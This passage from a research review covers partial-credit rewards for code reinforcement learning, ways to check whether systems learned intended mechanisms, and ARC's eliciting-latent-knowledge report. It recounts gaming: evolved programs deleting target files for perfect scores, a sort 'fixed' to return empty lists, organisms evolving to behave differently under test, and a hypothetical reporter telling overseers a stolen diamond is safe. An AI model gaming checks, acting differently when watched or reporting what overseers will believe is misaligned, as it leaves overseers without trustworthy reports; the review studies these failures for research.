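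where ρ is the share of the model's current programs that pass the test, and N(ρ) estimates how many of the problem's tests have a similar ρ. The numerator gives harder tests more weight. The denominator makes similar tests share their influence, so a hundred easy tests no longer count a hundred times.

In their illustration, a problem has 100 easy tests with ρ = 0.95 and 10 hard ones with ρ = 0.20. Program A passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, while program B passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones. Their scores are:

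| Reward | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| binary | 0 | 0 |
| pass rate | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| weighted by difficulty only | 13.5 | 10.9 |
| VeRPO's weights | 0.14 | 0.41 |

Weighting tests by difficulty alone doesn't change the order, because there are so many easy tests. VeRPO's weights reverse the order and put B ahead. But B may not be closer to correct, since it fails half the easy tests. The method is based on the assumption that passing hard tests is a better sign of progress than passing easy ones.

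VeRPO also keeps a binary reward for full solutions, which shrinks with each extra attempt the model needs. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and compared it with a version trained by GRPO with binary reward. With one attempt per problem, VeRPO's average score over six benchmarks was 1.26 points higher. With up to four attempts, each using feedback from the last, it was 3.12 points higher. The largest gain was on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, where they also tested parts of the method separately:

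| Reward, with up to four attempts | Codeforces score |
|---|---|
| binary, with GRPO | 31.6% |
| pass rate alone | 29.4% |
| difficulty weights alone | 35.2% |
| VeRPO's weights alone | 37.6% |
| VeRPO without partial credit | 34.7% |
| full VeRPO | 40.4% |

The ordinary pass rate did worse than binary reward, consistent with Li and colleagues' results. VeRPO without partial credit still beat GRPO by 3.1 points, so about a third of the full gain came from other changes. VeRPO's binary part scored 35% to 36% when combined with the ordinary pass rate or with difficulty weights, hardly better than on its own. Partial credit added much more when the weights also corrected for the number of similar tests.

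Li and colleagues had also tried weighting tests by difficulty, without success. On their first model, the weighted reward gave a pass@1 of 40.4% and a pass@16 of 55.3%, compared with 40.6% and 57.6% for binary reward. But they set the weights before training, using programs from that model and two others, while VeRPO updates its weights as the model improves. Their reward also had no binary term and no correction for similar tests.

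In most cases they sorted each problem's tests into equal thirds, labelled easy, medium and hard. If 90% of a problem's tests are easy, most of the tests labelled "hard" are easy too. They were approximating the reward in *MiMo*, some details of which are not public. One version of that reward gives each difficulty level a fixed number of points and divides them among the level's tests, which also limits the influence of a large group of easy tests.

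### When leaving the code alone scores well

Counting tests equally causes more trouble when a model repairs existing software. Most of a repository's tests check features that already work, so they pass before the model has done anything. Suppose 100 tests check old features and five check the requested fix. Unchanged code passes 95.2% of the tests, while a patch that passes three of the five new tests but fails four of the old ones scores 94.3%.

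In *CodeLift*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on such repairs. When the reward was the ordinary pass rate, performance soon collapsed. The average penalty for breaking old features was 3.7 times the average reward for progress, and 58% of the positive advantages went to patches that left the pass rate unchanged.

Their alternative treats tests as one if exactly the same patches pass them, and gives more weight to those that fewer distinct kinds of patch pass. It also scores intermediate versions of the code, so that useful early edits earn credit even if the model later spoils them. The table shows how often one attempt resolved an issue in two standard benchmarks:

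| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro (Python) |
|---|---|---|
| none (before training) | 26.0% | 12.2% |
| binary | 34.6% | 16.5% |
| VeRPO, adapted to repositories | 34.5% | 19.5% |
| CodeLift, final patches only | 35.8% | 19.9% |
| full CodeLift | 38.3% | 20.2% |

VeRPO's advantage disappeared on Verified, where most issues resemble the single-file repairs in the training data. On Pro, where repairs often involve several files, both weighting methods beat binary reward by about three points. So the value of partial credit can depend on the benchmark, even for the same trained model.

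### Small amounts of credit

*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses partial credit for a different reason. Language models wrote its tests, and about 10% of the tests left after filtering were still invalid. A correct program can fail an invalid test, and binary reward then scores the program as a failure.

Their reward is 1.1 for passing every test, −0.1 for passing none, and a tenth of the pass rate otherwise. With Qwen3-32B, it raised scores on LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems, by 0.6 to 1.2 points compared with binary reward. The gain was largest when they left out the filter that removes invalid tests, which supports their explanation.

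Under GRPO, however, shrinking partial credit does not always change the update. If no program in a group passes every test and each passes at least one, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scaling, so the update is the same as with the ordinary pass rate. The smaller scale matters when a group contains a full solution, because it keeps the rewards of partly correct programs well below that of the full solution. These effects may explain why Zhang and colleagues found little difference between scales of 0.05 and 0.20.

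*Selective Left-Shift* (Samaraweera, 2026) keeps partial credit but discards the whole update if no program in the group earns the maximum reward. This avoids the updates that Li and colleagues found nearly useless, but it also prevents the model from learning from problems it can't yet solve.

### Credit for printing anything

Even the pass rate gives no signal if every program fails every test. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, therefore added rewards for more basic steps. In their benchmark, about a quarter of the failures produced no output, and a frequent mistake was to compute something and never print it. Binary reward gives such a program the same zero as one that isn't valid code. Their scale is:

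| What the program does | Functional reward |
|---|---|
| has invalid syntax | 0 |
| has valid syntax | 0.2 |
| runs without an error | 0.4 |
| prints anything | 0.6 |
| passes k of T tests | 0.6 + 0.4·k/T |

A program that ignores its input and prints "hello" earns 0.6. Such a program is the counterpart of the memoryless baseline on the copy task, except that here the designers chose to reward it. Passing the first of ten tests adds only 0.04, while a crash lowers the score by 0.4.

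Suppose a serious attempt crashes with probability c and otherwise passes a fraction f of the tests. It scores higher on average than printing "hello" only if f exceeds c/(1 − c). If it crashes 20% of the time, it must pass more than a quarter of the tests when it runs. If it crashes half the time, it can only match the score for printing "hello", even if it passes every test when it runs. The scale is good for teaching a model to print its answers, but it can train a model that still crashes often to avoid attempting anything difficult.

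Sijwali and Saha trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters and tested it on 20 problems. Before reinforcement learning, nine of its programs had valid syntax and none passed a test. After the longest training, 12 were valid and one passed at least one test. Two other versions trained by reinforcement learning produced three and five valid programs. These numbers are too small to establish an effect, and Sijwali and Saha list a comparison with binary reward as future work.

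The average rewards they report also don't fit the scale. The total reward is 0.6 times the functional reward plus 0.4 times a security score, and every program had the full security score of 1. With 12 valid programs out of 20, the average total should be at least 0.47, but they report 0.41, which the plain pass rate could have produced.

### Problems the model never solves

Partial credit may still help as a first stage of training, before a switch to binary reward. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with puzzles in an invented programming language for sorting robots by their coloured tapes. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B produced no correct program in 128 attempts per puzzle.

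The model learned nothing from binary reward alone. With pass-rate reward, its pass rate rose for about 100 updates and then levelled off, with fewer than 0.01% of programs fully correct. The researchers then switched from pass-rate to binary reward. Fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct for about the next 450 updates, and then the success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

Li and colleagues tried the same order, switching after 256 of their 768 updates, and got 40.6% pass@1 and 57.8% pass@16, almost the same as with binary reward throughout. The two results are compatible because Li and colleagues' models could already solve many of the training problems, so binary reward provided a training signal from the start.

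A pass-rate warm-up doesn't always work. On a harder family of puzzles, the pass rate rose a little, but the model never produced a full solution. Sun and colleagues then replaced the warm-up with practice on other puzzles. Those that involved similar pattern matching led to near-complete success, while equally difficult puzzles about numbers didn't help much.

The same gap between partial and full success appears outside programming. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a text reward that is higher when the output needs fewer single-character edits to match the target. One model's average reward rose to about 0.6 without any exact matches. Another model produced fewer exact matches with this reward than with a binary reward.

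### What would settle the question

The most useful next step would be to repeat Li and colleagues' comparison on larger models, since theirs had at most about seven billion parameters. The experiments on models with 30 and 32 billion parameters suggest that size alone doesn't make the ordinary pass rate work, since it collapsed on repository repairs, but that other forms of partial credit can help. A new comparison should also report separately on problems that the starting model never solves, because averaging them with problems it already solves could hide gains.

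The comparison should also include a learned critic, a second network that predicts the reward from a partly finished answer. GRPO and RLOO have no critic and give every part of a program the same credit. A critic could credit the particular lines that raise the expected reward, which might reduce the cancellation. But a critic trained on pass rates would learn to predict a high reward for the brute-force program. Fu and colleagues' progressive point matching avoids that problem by rewarding intermediate results, though it needs a reference solution.

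Researchers could also test directly whether a higher pass rate means a program is closer to correct. They could collect failed programs with different pass rates and have the model try to repair each one many times, with a limit on how much it may change. If programs with higher pass rates needed fewer attempts to repair, the pass rate would be a good measure of progress for that model. Without the limit, the model could rewrite the whole program, replacing the brute-force method with the correct one, and the result would count as a repair.

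## How to tell whether the intended mechanism was learned

Counting repair attempts would measure how far a failed program is from correct. A designer who wants a particular mechanism also has to check the systems that score perfectly, and researchers disagree about whether checking outputs is enough. On the copy task, a near-perfect score shows that a network stored the sequence, but not where it was stored or whether the network's method would work on longer sequences. To find out, researchers can test the network on longer sequences, record what it writes and reads, or tamper with its memory.

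### Perfect scores for broken programs

Sometimes the score doesn't even reflect the outputs. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects anecdotes from researchers who run evolutionary searches. In one search, programs were scored on how closely their output matched target outputs stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, but inspection showed that they were still broken. One program had deleted all the target files, and without them the test function gave perfect scores to that program and its peers.

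In another case, an evolutionary repair tool had to fix a faulty sorting program. The tests checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order. The tool made the program return an empty list every time, and the tests accepted that as sorted.

Looking at the outputs would expose both of these faults, but not a third. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved networks to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks made the right decisions but had almost no connections and used little of their sensory input. Food and poison had always been presented alternately, so a network could do well by reversing its most recent reward. Closer analysis revealed this shortcut, and presenting the objects in random order eliminated it.

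### Longer sequences than in training

A shortcut often relies on some regularity in the training examples, so it may fail when that regularity changes. Merrild and colleagues took the networks that had reached 0.999 on sequences of up to 10 vectors and tested them on sequences of 100. Some of the runs had started from the locality seed and others from champions of smaller tasks:

| Starting point | Bits per vector | Runs | Solved in training | Still correct at 100 vectors |
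|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain NEAT | 3 | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| plain NEAT | 5 | 20 | 12 | 11 |
| locality seed | 3 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| locality seed | 9 | 20 | 8 | 5 |
| 5-bit champions | 9 | 24 | 23 | 11 |
| 3-bit champions | 9 | 20 | 16 | 2 |

All 16 networks in the last row reached a training score of 0.999, so the score could not distinguish the two that had learned a general method from the 14 that had not. All five 3-bit champions had passed the length test, but most of their descendants lost that ability while adapting to wider vectors.

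The length test also reverses the ranking of 3-bit champions and the locality seed as starting points. In 20 runs, the 3-bit champions led to 16 solutions by training score, compared with eight from the locality seed, but two networks that passed the length test, compared with five. The 5-bit champions remained the best start, with 11 of 24 runs producing a network that passed.

Merrild and colleagues did not explain the failures. One flaw that would fit the pattern is a poor marker at the start of the tape. Suppose the marker is a vector of zeros. A random nine-bit vector has a 1 in 512 chance of matching it, and if the head jumps to the match instead of the marker, the network starts reading back from the wrong place. Only about 1% of the training sequences would contain a match, so more than half of the 50-sequence evaluations would contain none, and the network could score perfectly on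 those. Fifty sequences of 100 vectors each would contain about ten matches. With three-bit vectors, nearly half of the training sequences would contain a match, so selection would remove the flaw quickly.

Passing the length test rules out any method that works only for short sequences. It doesn't show where the memory is, because a network with enough internal state could also pass.

Much of the test's reputation comes from a comparison that Graves and colleagues made in 2014. They trained an LSTM, which had only internal state, and a Neural Turing Machine to copy sequences of up to 20 vectors. The LSTM failed on longer sequences, and the longer the sequence, the fewer vectors it copied correctly before its first errors. The Neural Turing Machine copied sequences of 30 and 50 vectors with very few mistakes.

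Failing the test doesn't prove that the mechanism is missing. When copying 120 vectors, the Neural Turing Machine repeated one, and every later vector came out one step late. The copy was nearly correct but had a high error. If a network made this mistake halfway through a sequence, Merrild's closeness score would be only about 0.75, because the late vectors would match their targets on about half the bits. The machine also had only 128 memory locations, and on longer sequences it overwrote what it had stored.

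Besides using longer sequences, a test can make a task harder by adding repetitions or widening the vectors. Graves and colleagues also trained their machine to repeat a sequence up to ten times and then output an end marker. When they asked for more repetitions, it kept repeating the sequence fairly accurately but produced the end marker after every repetition beyond the eleventh. It had learned to repeat but not to count past its training range. Merrild and colleagues varied the width of the vectors. Two of their eight nine-bit solutions from the locality seed could copy sequences of 100 vectors with 1,000 bits each, without further training.

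A system may also behave differently when someone tests it. Lehman and colleagues recount how Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms from evolving faster replication. His software tested each mutant in a separate environment and eliminated it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed constant at first, then rose. The test environment always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. Ofria switched to random inputs like those in the normal environment. The organisms then evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their replication, so some passed the test by luck. He solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent in the normal environment.

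### Recording the memory at work

Recording a network's internal signals can show whether it uses the intended procedure, which its outputs alone may not reveal. Merrild and colleagues recorded one of the two networks that could handle 1,000-bit vectors, logging the input, the answer, the write vector, the write gate, the jump and shift signals, the head's position and what it read at every time step. The recording shows that the head jumped once, at the switch signal, as the intended procedure requires.

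For this network, the recording is strong evidence of the mechanism, because the controller has no internal state and only the tape can supply the bits. The same recording from a machine with an LSTM controller would be weaker evidence, because that controller could write every vector to the tape and then answer from its internal state.

Graves and colleagues inferred the copying procedure by comparing recordings of what their machine wrote and read. It read from the same locations it had written to, in the same order, and what it read matched what it had written.

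On another task, the machine received several items, then one of them again as a query, and had to output the item that came next. Analysis showed that it wrote a compressed version of each item to memory as the item ended. After the query, it computed the compressed version again, searched the memory for it, and moved one location further on. The obvious reading of the recording, that the machine jumped straight to the right place, was therefore wrong.

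Researchers can also use a recording of where a model writes in memory to test a guess about its mechanism. In a sorting task, each vector had a priority, and Graves and colleagues suspected that the priority determined where the machine wrote the vector. They fitted a linear function of the priorities to the recorded write locations, and it matched them closely. The machine then read the locations in order, which gave the sorted sequence.

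### Erasing and swapping memories

Recordings show that a network wrote to and read from its memory, but not that its answer depended on what it read. Researchers can test this by changing the memory. On the copy task, they could erase the tape just before the network reproduces the sequence. A network that depends on the tape would then do no better than chance. But this would also erase the marker, so the network might fail because it couldn't find its place.

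Swapping tapes is more informative. Suppose that a researcher runs a network on two random sequences of the same length and exchanges the tapes just before the switch signal. A network that recalls from its tape should now recite the other sequence. Under the thresholded closeness score, the expected results are:

| Network | No swap | Swapped, compared with its own input | Swapped, compared with the other input |
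|---|---|---|---|
| always outputs 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| recalls from internal state | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| recalls from the tape | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The swap shows which memory the network used, but not whether it could have used the other. A network with a copy in each might answer from its internal state and use the tape only if that state failed.

*Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes a test of this kind on agents called Eko, which spent 30 hours in a world of blocks and recorded what they learned in memory files. One of their later goals was to build many towers. The world started with 12 blocks, enough for two towers, but nearly all of the 13 agents had discovered that throwing a rock hard enough produced more blocks. The researchers erased every mention of this technique from one agent's files and compared the edited agent with the original over five runs for each of four goals. The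 edited agent built two towers on average instead of six, and its scores on the other goals did not change. If the editing had damaged the files more generally, the other scores should have fallen too.

Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, tested language-model agents on shopping, programming and research tasks too long for the model's working context. The software periodically cleared the context, and the agent had to continue from files it had saved. Training rewarded only success at the task, with no bonus for using the files.

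Luo and colleagues split each run into three copies at the first such clearing. One copy kept its files, one had empty files with the same names, and one had files containing text of similar length from a different task of the same type. Empty files lowered the success rate by 14.1 percentage points and the wrong text lowered it by 11.5, so the agents depended on the files' content.

Another measure was how often an agent voluntarily saved something, retrieved it later and used it in an action. The agent with ordinary files did this in 8.0% of runs in the first quarter of training and 20.9% in the last. A comparison agent trained with the same reward had six special memory tools instead of files. It tried to use them in 53 of 261,941 responses and never did all three steps with any fact. Both agents succeeded on 26.6% of the programming tasks, so those scores alone would not have revealed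 the difference between them. On the other tasks, the agent with files did much better.

Removing a memory from a trained agent can exaggerate how much the task needs it. When Luo and colleagues restricted the trained agent to a single short file, its success rate on shopping fell from 97.1% to 0% because it kept trying to write to the files it no longer had. An agent trained from the start with only the short file learned to put everything there, and averaged 41.8% over all four types of task, compared with 54.4% for the full system. The drop to 0% therefore shows that the first agent had come to depend on its extra files, but it is little evidence that another agent would need them.

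### Notes that help whatever they contain

A drop in score after content is removed doesn't always mean that the content mattered. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that reuse experience from earlier tasks. Some of this experience is raw, such as a full record of a successful attempt, and the rest is condensed into general lessons.

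ReasoningBank, one of the systems they tested, uses only condensed lessons. It did worse on all four groups of web tasks when the researchers removed the lessons, but its performance barely fell, and sometimes rose slightly, when they replaced the lessons with meaningless symbols. Irrelevant or corrupted lessons had similarly small effects. The removal test alone would have suggested that the agent was applying what it had learned. Similarly, the agent in *MemHarness* did almost as well with randomly chosen source situations as with the correct ones.

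By contrast, in systems that used both raw records and condensed lessons, removing the raw records or replacing them with unrelated ones caused large drops in performance on most tasks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that condensed lessons are often too vague to guide an action, and that the models rely more on the current context than on retrieved advice. The files in Luo's experiment held facts about the task in progress, which may be why their content mattered more.

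Sometimes no change to the memory makes a difference. On one set of 100 questions that required combining several facts, an agent got 62 right with its memory intact and 63 to 65 right with parts of it emptied, shuffled or replaced. Zhao and colleagues attribute such results to knowledge the model already has. A test like this can't show whether the agent would use its memory on a task that needed it, so researchers should first check that the agent performs poorly without its memory.

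### When nobody can check the answer

Researchers could test the copy task at 100 vectors because they knew the right answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a theoretical report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), considers what happens when the right answers are unknown. It describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor calculates what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. Some actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the picture would still look fine.

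The predictor may represent the theft internally, because it has to work out what happens in the room to predict the video. The designers therefore add a second component, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on cases simple enough for people to judge correctly. At least two kinds of reporter fit such data:

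- The **direct translator** finds what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- The **human simulator** works out what a person who saw the video and the actions would believe, and gives that as its answer.

As long as people judge correctly, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers and have the same training error. But if a thief fools the camera, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If people mislabel 20 of 1,000 training cases, a perfect direct translator gets those 20 marked wrong, and a perfect human simulator reproduces the mistakes and gets full marks. Process supervision has the same weakness if people approve steps that only look right.

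ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Christiano and colleagues look for solutions by taking two roles. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" looks for a possible case in which that method would produce a bad reporter.

Several of the proposals improve the training data. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the results truthfully. A reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer would get these cases wrong, but one that checks for every trick a person could think of would get them right and still miss tricks based on physics that people don't know. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but the predictor might acquire knowledge much more easily than assistants could explain it. People could instead adopt the best predictive model outright, but it might contain nothing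 recognisable as a diamond, and then they couldn't use it to label the data.

Other proposals penalise features that a human simulator is likely to have:

| What the penalty discourages | Why it might work | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| complexity | a simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning | translating from a very large predictor could be more complex still |
| long computation | a translator can reuse the predictor's work | imitating people may be easy on the training cases |
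| reliance on late stages of the prediction | a simulator needs the finished video | the predictor may establish what people will believe before it establishes what is true |
| compatibility with many predictors | a simulator needs only the video, so almost any predictor will do | a simulator can check for the expected predictor and give nonsense with any other |
| inconsistency between cases | a simulator considers each case separately | a reporter can learn to look consistent |

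In the third counterexample, a thief first rigs the camera to show the diamond permanently, and will steal it only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether the thief will take it. A reporter trained to answer early can save work by answering "safe" as soon as either the diamond is certain to stay or people are certain to believe it has stayed. If this shortcut never causes an error in training, the penalty favours it.

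These counterexamples only have to be possible, because Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case. The counterexamples don't show that ordinary training would produce a human simulator, and Christiano and colleagues call it "not obvious" which reporter training would find. They also consider some of the penalties promising, especially those on computation combined with consistency checks. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

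In principle, a researcher could use the swap test to tell the two reporters apart by changing the predictor's internal record of where the diamond is and leaving the predicted video unchanged. The direct translator's answer would change, but the human simulator's would not. The researcher knows which cell to change on a Neural Turing Machine's tape. In a large predictor, someone would first have to find which internal values represent the diamond, which is the problem ARC set out to solve.
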